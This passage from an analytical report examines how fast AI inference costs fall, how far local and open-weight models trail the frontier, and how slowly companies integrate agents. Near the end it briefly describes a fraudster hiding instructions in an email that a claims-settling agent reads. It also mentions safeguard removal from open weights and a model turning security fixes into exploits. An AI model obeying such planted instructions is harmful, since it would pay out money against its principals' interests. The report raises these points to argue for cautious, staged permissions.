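*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the chips used in machine learning doubled their performance per dollar about every two years. Epoch AI's more recent figure is an increase of 49% a year. At these rates, an operation would become about 32 or 54 times cheaper over a decade. Such gains can recur, and they have the longest record of any cause in this section. In Emberson and Roodman's comparison, computation became 1.5 times cheaper a year from 1940 to 2001.

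Chip makers also gained up to a factor of ten by building chips that calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. That gain is closer to a one-off, because designers can't keep shortening the numbers for long.

### Smaller models and distillation

A language model with $N$ parameters does about $2N$ operations for each token it reads or writes, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. Better data and better post-training let small models reach scores that once required large ones, as with Olmo 3.1 Think. Data and post-training can improve again, but the amount of knowledge a small model can store is limited.

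The venture capital firm a16z adds that developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. Training a model on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. If users later run $T$ tokens through it, the total over the model's life is

$$6ND + 2NT$$

Chinchilla gives the best model for a fixed training budget, which covers only the first term. For a popular model the second term is much larger, so making $N$ smaller and training for longer lowers the total. Once developers have found the best balance between model size and training length for their level of use, they gain little more this way unless use keeps growing.

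Distillation is another way to shrink a model. Developers use a large model, the teacher, to answer many questions, then train a smaller model, the student, on the answers. This gives the student worked solutions to the problems it needs to learn, which are rare in ordinary text. For a given teacher and student size, developers can get this gain only about once, but they can repeat the process when they have a better teacher or a better way to train students.

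### Doing less work per token

In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters form many separate groups, and a small component called the router picks a few groups for each token. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, it does a twentieth of the arithmetic of a "dense" model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token. However, the provider still needs enough memory to hold all trillion parameters.

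Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that mixture-of-experts models made up much of the cost-quality frontier for open-weight models at medium and high prices. Dense models were still cheaper at the lowest scores, perhaps because each group of parameters needs a minimum size to be useful. Developers can switch from dense models only once, but they can then keep reducing the fraction of parameters the model uses until the groups get too small or the routing overhead becomes too large.

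Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter and usually loses some accuracy. Going below one bit per parameter would require merging or deleting parameters, so quantisation alone can cut memory from the 16-bit level by at most a factor of 16. a16z already doubted in 2024 that quantisation would keep producing rapid gains. The savings from quantisation also overlap with those from low-precision chips, so multiplying the two would count part of the gain twice.

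### Batching and caching

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and fills 100 gigabytes. On a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and does $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, reading the parameters takes 25 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.1 milliseconds. If the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

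If the provider handles 250 users' requests together, the chip reads the parameters once and writes 250 tokens in about the same 25 milliseconds, so the cost per token falls almost 250-fold. Adding more users doesn't lower it further, because the arithmetic now takes as long as the reading. In practice the limit comes sooner, since each conversation also takes up memory. Batching is therefore a large but one-time gain, and a machine with a single user benefits little from it.

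Providers have found other savings of this kind. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. AI Frontier, an unsigned explainer site that shares its name with the newsletter cited earlier, estimates the combined effect of quantisation, speculative decoding and better batching at 5 to 10 times more queries per chip over three years. It gives no calculation, so the figure is only a rough guide.

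Caching matters most for agents. A typical harness resends the whole record of the agent's work to the model at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the record ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has received 2.55 million in total. A provider can store the intermediate results for the unchanged part of the record and reuse them. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal price, which makes this agent's input about seven times cheaper. Once nearly all the repeated text is cached, caching can't cut the cost further.

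### Thinner profit margins

Prices can also fall because providers take less profit. A provider that keeps 70% of the price as profit can cut its price by at most a factor of 3.3 before selling at a loss. Competition from open-weight models puts pressure on profits because any company with chips can sell access to them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

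Some critics think providers already sell too cheaply. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compares AI pricing to a drug dealer's free first dose and expects prices to rise once customers depend on the product. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that lower margins had caused the price declines it measured, but companies publish too little about their costs to settle this. If the critics are right, part of the recent price decline will reverse.

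Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributed. They assumed that competition keeps margins on open-weight models thin, so those models' prices follow technical progress. They then divided out the fall in chip prices, and called what remained algorithmic progress. Comparing open-weight models with the whole market gives the effect of competition. Their rates for the cheapest models at a given score yield these yearly factors:

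| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

"Algorithms" here includes distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better data, so the category mixes one-off gains with recurring ones. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond.

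### What the price series measure

Published rates of decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers measure different things.

Epoch AI's best-known series tracks token prices. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold, such as GPT-4's score, and listed the cheapest model above it at each date. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. Prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, and the median rose to 200-fold when they used only data from January 2024 on. The analysis uses only 36 distinct prices, and some of the lines have only four points. It also leaves out reasoning models, whose token prices would be misleading because they write many more tokens.

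Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark, including reasoning tokens, from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, though the data for SWE-bench Verified were too sparse to rule out no decline. Emberson and Roodman used a similar measure, the lowest cost per question at a given score, on five tests of mathematics, science and games since 2023. They found that costs fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Costs fell more slowly for games (39% to 43% a quarter) than for mathematics (50% to 52%).

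All three series assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, and few real buyers do. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure the whole market, as a statistical agency would for a consumer price index. The method is a regression:

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

Here $p$ is a model's listed price per token, $\theta$ is its capability, estimated from 64 benchmarks, and $\delta_t$ is a separate number for each month. Changes in $\delta_t$ measure how the price moved at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is a factor of only 1.7 per year.

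Zhu's result is sensitive to how capability is measured. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it slowed the decline to 29% a year, with an interval that included no decline. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and the distances are much harder to measure.

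*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks prices by market tier. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier.

| Series | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | 50-fold (median) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
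| Du | Token prices by market tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Token price across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

The difference between the cheapest model and the average one explains only part of this spread. When Zhu followed the cheapest model above a threshold, its price still fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. Many models had passed Zhu's thresholds by 2025, and prices fall faster for new capabilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell by 66% a quarter when a capability level was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the developer of the first model to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up, though they didn't test this.

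The o3 example that opened this section involves a new level of capability. The cost fell 725-fold within 18 months, which is at least 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold.

### Why cheaper tokens can make a task more expensive

A user pays for finished work. If a model charges $p$ per token, uses $n$ tokens per attempt and succeeds with probability $q$, and checking is free, one success costs on average

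$$\frac{p \times n}{q}$$

A new model can have a lower token price than an old one and cost more per attempt, but still cost less per success. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens per attempt, so each attempt costs 10 cents. A new reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 100,000 per attempt, so each attempt costs 20 cents. If the old model succeeds 25% of the time and the new one 80%, a success costs 40 cents on average with the old model and 25 cents with the new one.

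At the frontier, higher token use has outweighed lower token prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 on an early version of the ARC puzzles. Part of the measured progress came from this higher spending. Among the cheapest models for their quality, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on mathematics and programming.

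Ord has argued that this burden will last, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all users but has to pay for inference at every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so a task that is expensive today may not stay expensive. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) recounts Epoch's main example. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. Newer models can use fewer tokens on old problems, even though they use more on the hardest ones. The bill falls as much as the token count only if the price per token is the same for both models.

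No series yet shows what has happened to the cost of finished work across the market. Zhu tried three versions, in which the cost per task, adjusted for capability, rose 36% a year from April 2025, rose 120% a year from September 2025, and fell 38% a year from March 2026. All three intervals include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in an earlier version of the paper. The main weakness is that Zhu applied token counts from one measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. Zhu's data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their quality in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold decline.

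Agents could push the cost per task up further, since they send many requests to complete one job. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that the consultancy Gartner expects the inference cost of an agent-based process to grow more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models. Some of that growth will come from agents doing more work per process rather than from the same work getting more expensive.

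### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, which is lower than other estimates of about 6-fold and 16- to 60-fold. The gap is partly because the higher estimates are for the compute needed to train a model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of running it. If a developer follows Chinchilla and increases model size and data in proportion, training compute grows with the square of model size, while running cost grows only in proportion to model size. So a method that cuts training compute ninefold cuts running cost threefold. On this basis, the 6-fold estimate becomes 2.4-fold, and 16- to 60-fold becomes about 4- to 8-fold.

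Researchers also use "progress" to mean either how much less compute the leader needs to reach a new level of capability or how much less a follower needs to match an existing one. A follower can distil the leader's model, copy published methods and avoid the leader's failed experiments. Suppose the leader used 1,000 units of compute. A year later, it might need 300 to reach the same level without a teacher model, whereas a follower with access to the leader's outputs might need 20. Progress is then about 3-fold by the first definition and 50-fold by the second.

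The highest estimates, 16- to 60-fold, apply to catching up with capabilities that already exist. They help predict how fast those capabilities get cheaper, but using them in the formula for frontier quality would greatly overestimate progress there.

### What ten years of compounding would imply

At 5-fold a year, ten years of decline multiply to

$$5^{10} \approx 10^7$$

or about ten million. At Epoch's median of 50-fold, they multiply to $50^{10} \approx 10^{17}$. A bill as large as the world's yearly output, roughly $100 trillion, would shrink to a tenth of a cent. Nobody should extend that rate for a decade.

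Even the lower rate is faster than that of any other technology in Emberson and Roodman's comparison. The cost of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year on average from 2001 to 2025, or about 450-fold per decade. Battery costs fell 1.16-fold a year, and household electricity costs fell 1.05-fold.

The price of electricity limits how far the cost of an answer can fall. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 0.04 cents that Luna's answer costs would buy 18,000 joules. After a ten-million-fold fall, it would buy 0.0018 joules. Leading chips do very roughly $10^{12}$ operations per joule, and if they improve tenfold in the next decade, as they did in the last, 0.0018 joules will power $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ operations. A model with 10 billion parameters needs slightly more than that to process a single token, and the question alone contains many tokens. A capability that is already cheap therefore can't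 keep getting five times cheaper every year until 2036, unless much smaller models can answer the same questions.

Expensive capabilities have further to fall in price. The $3,000 ARC task would cost 0.03 cents after a ten-million-fold fall, close to what a science question costs on Luna now. Chips improving at 49% a year would supply a factor of 54 over ten years. Another fourfold reduction from quantisation and a fivefold gain from better serving would bring the total to about 1,100. Smaller models and better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 9,000, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is slightly higher, but developers would have to sustain the pace for ten years on one fixed capability.

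At 50-fold a year, physics rules out even the expensive case on hardware gains alone. An ordinary chip erases information as it calculates, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least

$$kT \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. A perfect chip that erased only one bit per operation would be about 350 million times as efficient as today's. To reach $10^{17}$, software would have to supply another factor of nearly 300 million.

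Commercial limits will probably be the first to stop prices falling. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge in October 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at 7 cents per million tokens. It was also the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, so a customer who needed only GPT-3's much lower quality saved nothing. Providers have little reason to maintain a weaker product when the price is already so low, and networks, staff and customer support cost money however small the model is.

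### If frontier quality stopped improving

Whether costs would keep falling after a plateau depends on how much of the cheapening comes from progress at the frontier.

Zhu's data suggest that much of the price decline might depend on new models. Individual models' prices fell only 7% a year, because providers rarely cut them. Nearly all of the overall decline came in months when new models were released. In September 2025, for example, most of the drop came from GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI sells as smaller versions of GPT-5. If no new flagship appeared, developers might release fewer cheap versions, and they would have no better model to use in training small ones. Work on frontier models also produces methods and chips that later make small models cheaper.

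But the new models that lowered the price weren't the best ones. A plateau rules out better flagships, but developers could still release models that match the old quality for less. They wouldn't need a better teacher model to make the best capability of 2026 cheaper, because models that have it already exist and can serve as teachers. Progress at the frontier also doesn't guarantee falling prices. Zhu's index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although frontier models kept improving.

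A plateau would also give companies more reason to make existing models efficient. Suppose inference on one model costs its developer $c$ a month, and an engineering project would cut this by a share $s$. If the model stays in use for $L$ more months, the project is worth doing when it costs less than

$$s \times c \times L$$

If $c$ is $100 million and a project would save half of it, the developer can justify spending up to $300 million on the project for a model it will replace in six months, and up to $3 billion for one it will use for five years. In the second case, a company might even design chips for one particular model, which makes no sense if a better model will arrive before the chips are ready. Longer use also favours training smaller models for longer, because $T$ in the earlier formula grows with the years of use.

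Rivals would catch up too, since the leader would no longer be pulling ahead. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that developers already struggle to profit from an advantage that lasts only weeks or months. At a plateau, several companies would soon sell models of about the same quality and compete mainly on price.

The best evidence on the likely speed is Emberson and Roodman's data, which show cost declines slowing as a capability level ages. If frontier quality stopped improving, no new levels would appear and all the existing ones would age. If the cost of the last frontier level fell at first by 66% a quarter, and that rate slowed steadily to 32% over two years, the level would become about 350 times cheaper. If the cost then fell by 32% a quarter for eight more years, the total reduction over the ten years would be about 80 million-fold. If it instead fell 1.7-fold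 a year for those eight years, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the total would be about 25,000-fold.

The lower figure is safer to plan with, because better chips alone provide close to 1.7-fold a year. Cost floors make the higher figure, which would cut a $3,000 task to 12 cents, unlikely. Both figures may be too high, however, because even old levels of capability got cheaper while the frontier was advancing and small models were benefiting from that progress, and no one has observed prices after it stopped.

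The effect on prices would also depend on why models plateaued. If better models became too hard to make, developers could move money and chips from training to making inference cheaper. A plateau caused by a collapse in investment would be worse for customers. Bankrupt developers might sell their chips cheaply, but any surviving company that had been selling below cost would have to raise its prices.

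## Running capable models on local machines

Part of the forecast's third claim is that models of a given capability will run on smaller machines over time. This depends on what hardware people own and whether anyone releases good enough models for it.

### What limits a local model

A model has to fit in the machine's memory. If it has 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, it takes up

$$30 \times 10^9 \times \frac{4}{8} \text{ bytes} = 15 \text{ gigabytes}$$

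The machine also needs memory for supporting software and for the cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text in the conversation so far. Epoch AI calculated what size of model fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory that sold for under $2,500 in August 2025. The cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes and the software about 2, which leaves room for a 4-bit model of roughly 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which increases the cache to about 16 gigabytes and reduces the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters.

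With a single user, speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory. With a memory bandwidth of $B$ gigabytes a second and $W$ gigabytes to read per token,

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{B}{W}$$

A machine that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can therefore get at most $1000/15 \approx 67$ tokens a second from the 30-billion-parameter model. That is faster than people read, but 20,000 tokens of reasoning would still take five minutes.

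Mixture-of-experts models run faster than dense models of the same size because the chip reads only some of the parameters for each token. A model with 120 billion parameters that uses 5 billion at a time takes up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, but the chip reads only 2.5 gigabytes per token. Apple's M4 Max, which comes with up to 128 gigabytes of memory and reads 546 gigabytes a second, could in principle generate 218 tokens a second with this model, compared with 9 for a dense model of the same size. Both models still need 60 gigabytes of memory, which most laptops don't have.

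Power and heat are the other limits. A laptop with a 70-watt-hour battery lasts less than two hours if its chip draws 40 watts. Phones have no fan, so they slow their chips under a steady load to avoid overheating. A phone that can spare 4 gigabytes for a model and reads 60 gigabytes a second could hold 8 billion parameters and write at most 15 tokens a second. The same 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take 22 minutes, even if the phone never slowed down.

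An office server has mains power, proper cooling and room for several cards. If many employees use it at once, it can also batch their requests.

### How far models on one graphics card trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long models that run on a single gaming graphics card take to match frontier performance. It fitted one line to the scores of the best open-weight models small enough for Nvidia's top gaming card at each date and another to the scores of frontier models, then measured the average gap between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

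For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% the following July. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to prepare for, is consistent with that.

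Epoch AI has not updated this estimate, but its newer data allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier was at about that level in March 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6. That is a lag of 11 months, near the top of that estimate's range. This is weak evidence because it rests on one model, whose score has an uncertainty interval from 141 to 151. The score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to fit on a gaming card might do slightly worse.

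### Why estimates of the open-weight lag differ

Better-known figures compare the frontier with the best open-weight model of any size. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or 7 index points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

Few people could run these open models at home. The largest open-weight models have about 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, or 25 times the memory of an RTX 5090. A hospital or bank can run such a model privately on its own servers, so this lag matters for organisations, while the relevant lag for a laptop owner is the one for models that fit on a single card.

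Epoch's figure also depends on its rule for when a model has caught up. For each day, Epoch finds the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counts the open model as level if it beats the frontier in at least 5% of those samples. This rule favors open models. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

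The gap in points gives a similar answer. If the frontier improves by $g$ points a year and open models are $\Delta$ points behind, the lag is roughly

$$L = \frac{\Delta}{g}$$

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months. At 6 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning, the same gap would be 16 months. A lag in months can therefore shrink because the frontier has sped up, even if open models are no closer in ability.

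The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind the frontier, on a par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. The two models scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, a public test (90% and 91%). On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. A developer can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, but not for tests it has never seen. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its tests before it knew the results.

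The lag also varies with the kind of work. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) supports that caution, since it also put the model level with Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity but overall only level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

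| Estimate | Open-weight models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Those that fit on one gaming card | 6.3 to 12.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Best of any size | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best of any size | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |

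Most of these estimates measure how long ago a closed model was as good as today's open one. Even when this lag is short, the open model can be far behind the best model now available. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal page, calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but by then the closed frontier was at 60.

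Open-weight models also trailed closed ones in cybersecurity. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps so far with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was soon to become open-weight. It did better than GLM-5.2, but completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cybersecurity lag at 6 to 7 months.

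Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap hides which capabilities the models have. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that the best open-weight models are about half a year behind closed models, and those that run on a single graphics card about a year behind. The lag is probably longer on long agent tasks.

### How many queries a local model can answer

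In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of today's AI use could move to local machines. They gave about a million queries to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. Half of the queries were requests that people had typed into ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions on subjects such as mathematics and physics, and two smaller sets came from difficult multiple-choice exams. Each query was a single question with a single answer.

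Local models can answer 88.7% of the queries, but this headline figure counts a query as answered if the best local model for that query gets it right, so it assumes the user knows in advance which model to pick. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 71.4% and needs one of the machines with 128 gigabytes. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, averaged 57.5%.

Choosing the best of many answers also raises scores through luck. One of the exams has ten options per question, and if ten models guessed independently, at least one would be right 65% of the time. This may partly explain why the local models together beat the cloud models on three of the four sets, since there were more local models to choose from.

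The local models together answered 97.8% of the real ChatGPT requests at least as well as Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025, as judged by another AI model. This suggests that local models can already handle most everyday questions as well as a good 2025 chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work for hours, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the same broad patterns in tests with several turns.

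Their measure of efficiency, intelligence per watt, is average accuracy divided by average power:

$$\text{intelligence per watt} = \frac{\text{share of queries answered correctly}}{\text{average power in watts}}$$

The performance per watt of local models improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. The factor of 3.1 is the rise in the share of queries answered, from 23.2% to 71.3%. That share can't exceed 100%, so on these queries better models can add at most another factor of 1.4. Any larger gain would have to come from lower power use or from harder queries that leave room for improvement.

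Energy per query matters more for battery life because it includes the time each answer takes. By this measure, efficiency improved 18-fold, mostly because newer hardware generates answers faster.

Cloud chips were still at least 1.4 times as efficient as local chips running the same model. Even so, Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that sending each query to a suitable local or cloud model would cut energy, computation and cost by 60% to 80%. Since local chips are less efficient, the saving must come mainly from using smaller models for easy queries. Software that chooses correctly between local and cloud models 80% of the time would capture about 80% of the possible saving.

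### Skills fit into small models more easily than facts

How much further a 30-billion-parameter model can improve depends on how much capability fits into each parameter. Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" for this. They define a model's density as the size of the smallest reference model that performs equally well, divided by the model's own size. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), they fitted the law to 29 open-weight models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months.

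That rate is hard to reconcile with a common illustration of the law, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. A tenfold reduction in three years means that the required size halves about every 11 months. At the law's rate, it would have shrunk more than a thousandfold in that time.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that the law applies to skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not to facts. A model can learn a more compact method for solving equations, but it has to store the year an obscure museum opened because it can't work out the date. Li cites earlier research estimating that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters could hold at most about 15 gigabytes of facts.

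To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some asked when an institution was founded, and others asked for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size ($R^2$ = 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used per token. So these models can run faster on a local machine, but they still need the memory to hold all their parameters if they are to know as much.

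Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models it rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This clearly rules out the densing law for facts, but it is consistent with slow progress over ten years. Taken at face value, 0.13 points a month would mean that density doubles about every three years, and the top of Li's interval would mean that it doubles about every 14 months. Small models can also look facts up. Li cites a study in which retrieval from outside sources succeeded where the models' memory failed, and a laptop's drive can hold far more text than a model's parameters can.

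### What could keep capable models off local machines

Memory may stay expensive. The head of SK Hynix, one of the largest makers of memory chips, expects the current shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers worry about scarcity, but demand from data centres is strong. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026.

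If the forecast is right, phones and laptops will gain little memory in the first half of the decade, and local models will improve only as fast as developers can fit more capability into the same memory. Memory would have time to catch up in the second half. A typical machine that stayed at 32 gigabytes until 2030 and then doubled its memory every three years would have 128 gigabytes in 2036.

Scarce computing power could also encourage local use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference capacity. If cloud providers respond by raising prices or limiting use, people who already own a capable machine have more reason to run models on it.

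Long contexts are a more serious problem, because agents produce so much text. Epoch's figures for an 8,000-token conversation imply that the cache for 100,000 tokens would take 80 to 90 gigabytes, several times as much memory as a 30-billion-parameter model itself. Newer designs need less, sometimes far less. Processing the text also takes time. At two operations per parameter per token, reading 100,000 tokens with a model of that size takes $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 200 seconds on a laptop that does $3 \times 10^{13}$ a second.

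Each agent needs its own cache, so running several at once takes more memory. With a 30-billion-parameter model loaded, an RTX 5090 has room for one 8,000-token conversation but not quite enough for a second. A machine with more memory can batch the agents' requests, so memory would usually run out before the agents slowed each other down much. A data centre can spread the agents over more machines if the customer pays for them.

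Developers may also stop releasing weights. Meta and Alibaba released the weights of many earlier models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the companies' own services. Safety concerns could also lead developers to withhold weights. AISI points out that once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

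Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, so local capability can stall but can't easily decline. If every developer near the frontier stopped releasing weights while closed models kept improving, local models would fall behind by about another month every month. One strong developer that kept releasing its weights would be enough to prevent this, and several Chinese companies still release their best models. That could change quickly if those companies decided they could earn more by selling access, or if governments banned releases.

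### What happens to the lag if the frontier stops

If frontier quality levelled off, open-weight developers would have a fixed level of ability to match. Their lag in months might look worse at first. If the best open model matched the frontier of six months before the plateau, and no better open model came out, it would be a year behind six months into the plateau. But the gap in ability would stop growing, and each new open model would reduce it. If open models kept gaining 14 index points a year, they would close the present 8-point gap in about seven months. They would probably take longer, because some of their recent gains came from copying the methods and outputs of frontier models that were still improving.

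Getting the same ability onto a single card would take longer still. Suppose the open model that matched the last frontier model had 1.6 trillion parameters. Shrinking it to 30 billion would require about a 53-fold reduction, or 5.7 doublings of density. At one doubling every 3.5 months, the rate Li gives for the densing law, this would take 20 months. At one every 11 months, it would take a little over five years. Either would fit comfortably within a decade if the plateau began soon, but both estimates assume that developers could keep shrinking models at the same rate without a better frontier model to learn from.

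Local hardware would then limit how far the gap could close. A local model could come close to the last frontier model on reasoning and everyday writing. It would still be less accurate on rare facts unless it could look them up, and it would be slow on problems that need very long reasoning. A laptop might also have memory for only two or three copies of the model, while a data centre could run a hundred on one job.

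## How systems grow around a model, and how slowly

A company that buys access to a capable model, or installs one on its own server, must still connect it to the company's data, software, rules and routines before any of its work changes. The pace of this integration largely determines whether use will keep spreading for a decade, which is the forecast's fourth claim. It also bears on the second claim, because a model that can open a customer's file can finish work that it otherwise could not.

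### From a capable model to changed work

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle small claims, which first requires giving it data. Policies may be in one database, photographs of the damage in an email archive and repair prices in a spreadsheet. Experienced staff may never have written down how they spot a suspicious claim. Engineers can often connect two modern databases in days, but recording what the staff know takes longer, and privacy rules may prevent the insurer from sharing some records with an outside provider.

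The agent also needs permissions. A search tool only has to read files, but an agent that settles claims must be able to pay out money. If it also reads emails from strangers, a fraudster can hide instructions in one. A careful company starts with read access, then lets the agent propose payments, and lets it make them only after some months without trouble.

Checking has a pace of its own, which depends on how often the relevant cases turn up. If an agent makes a serious mistake in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

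$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$
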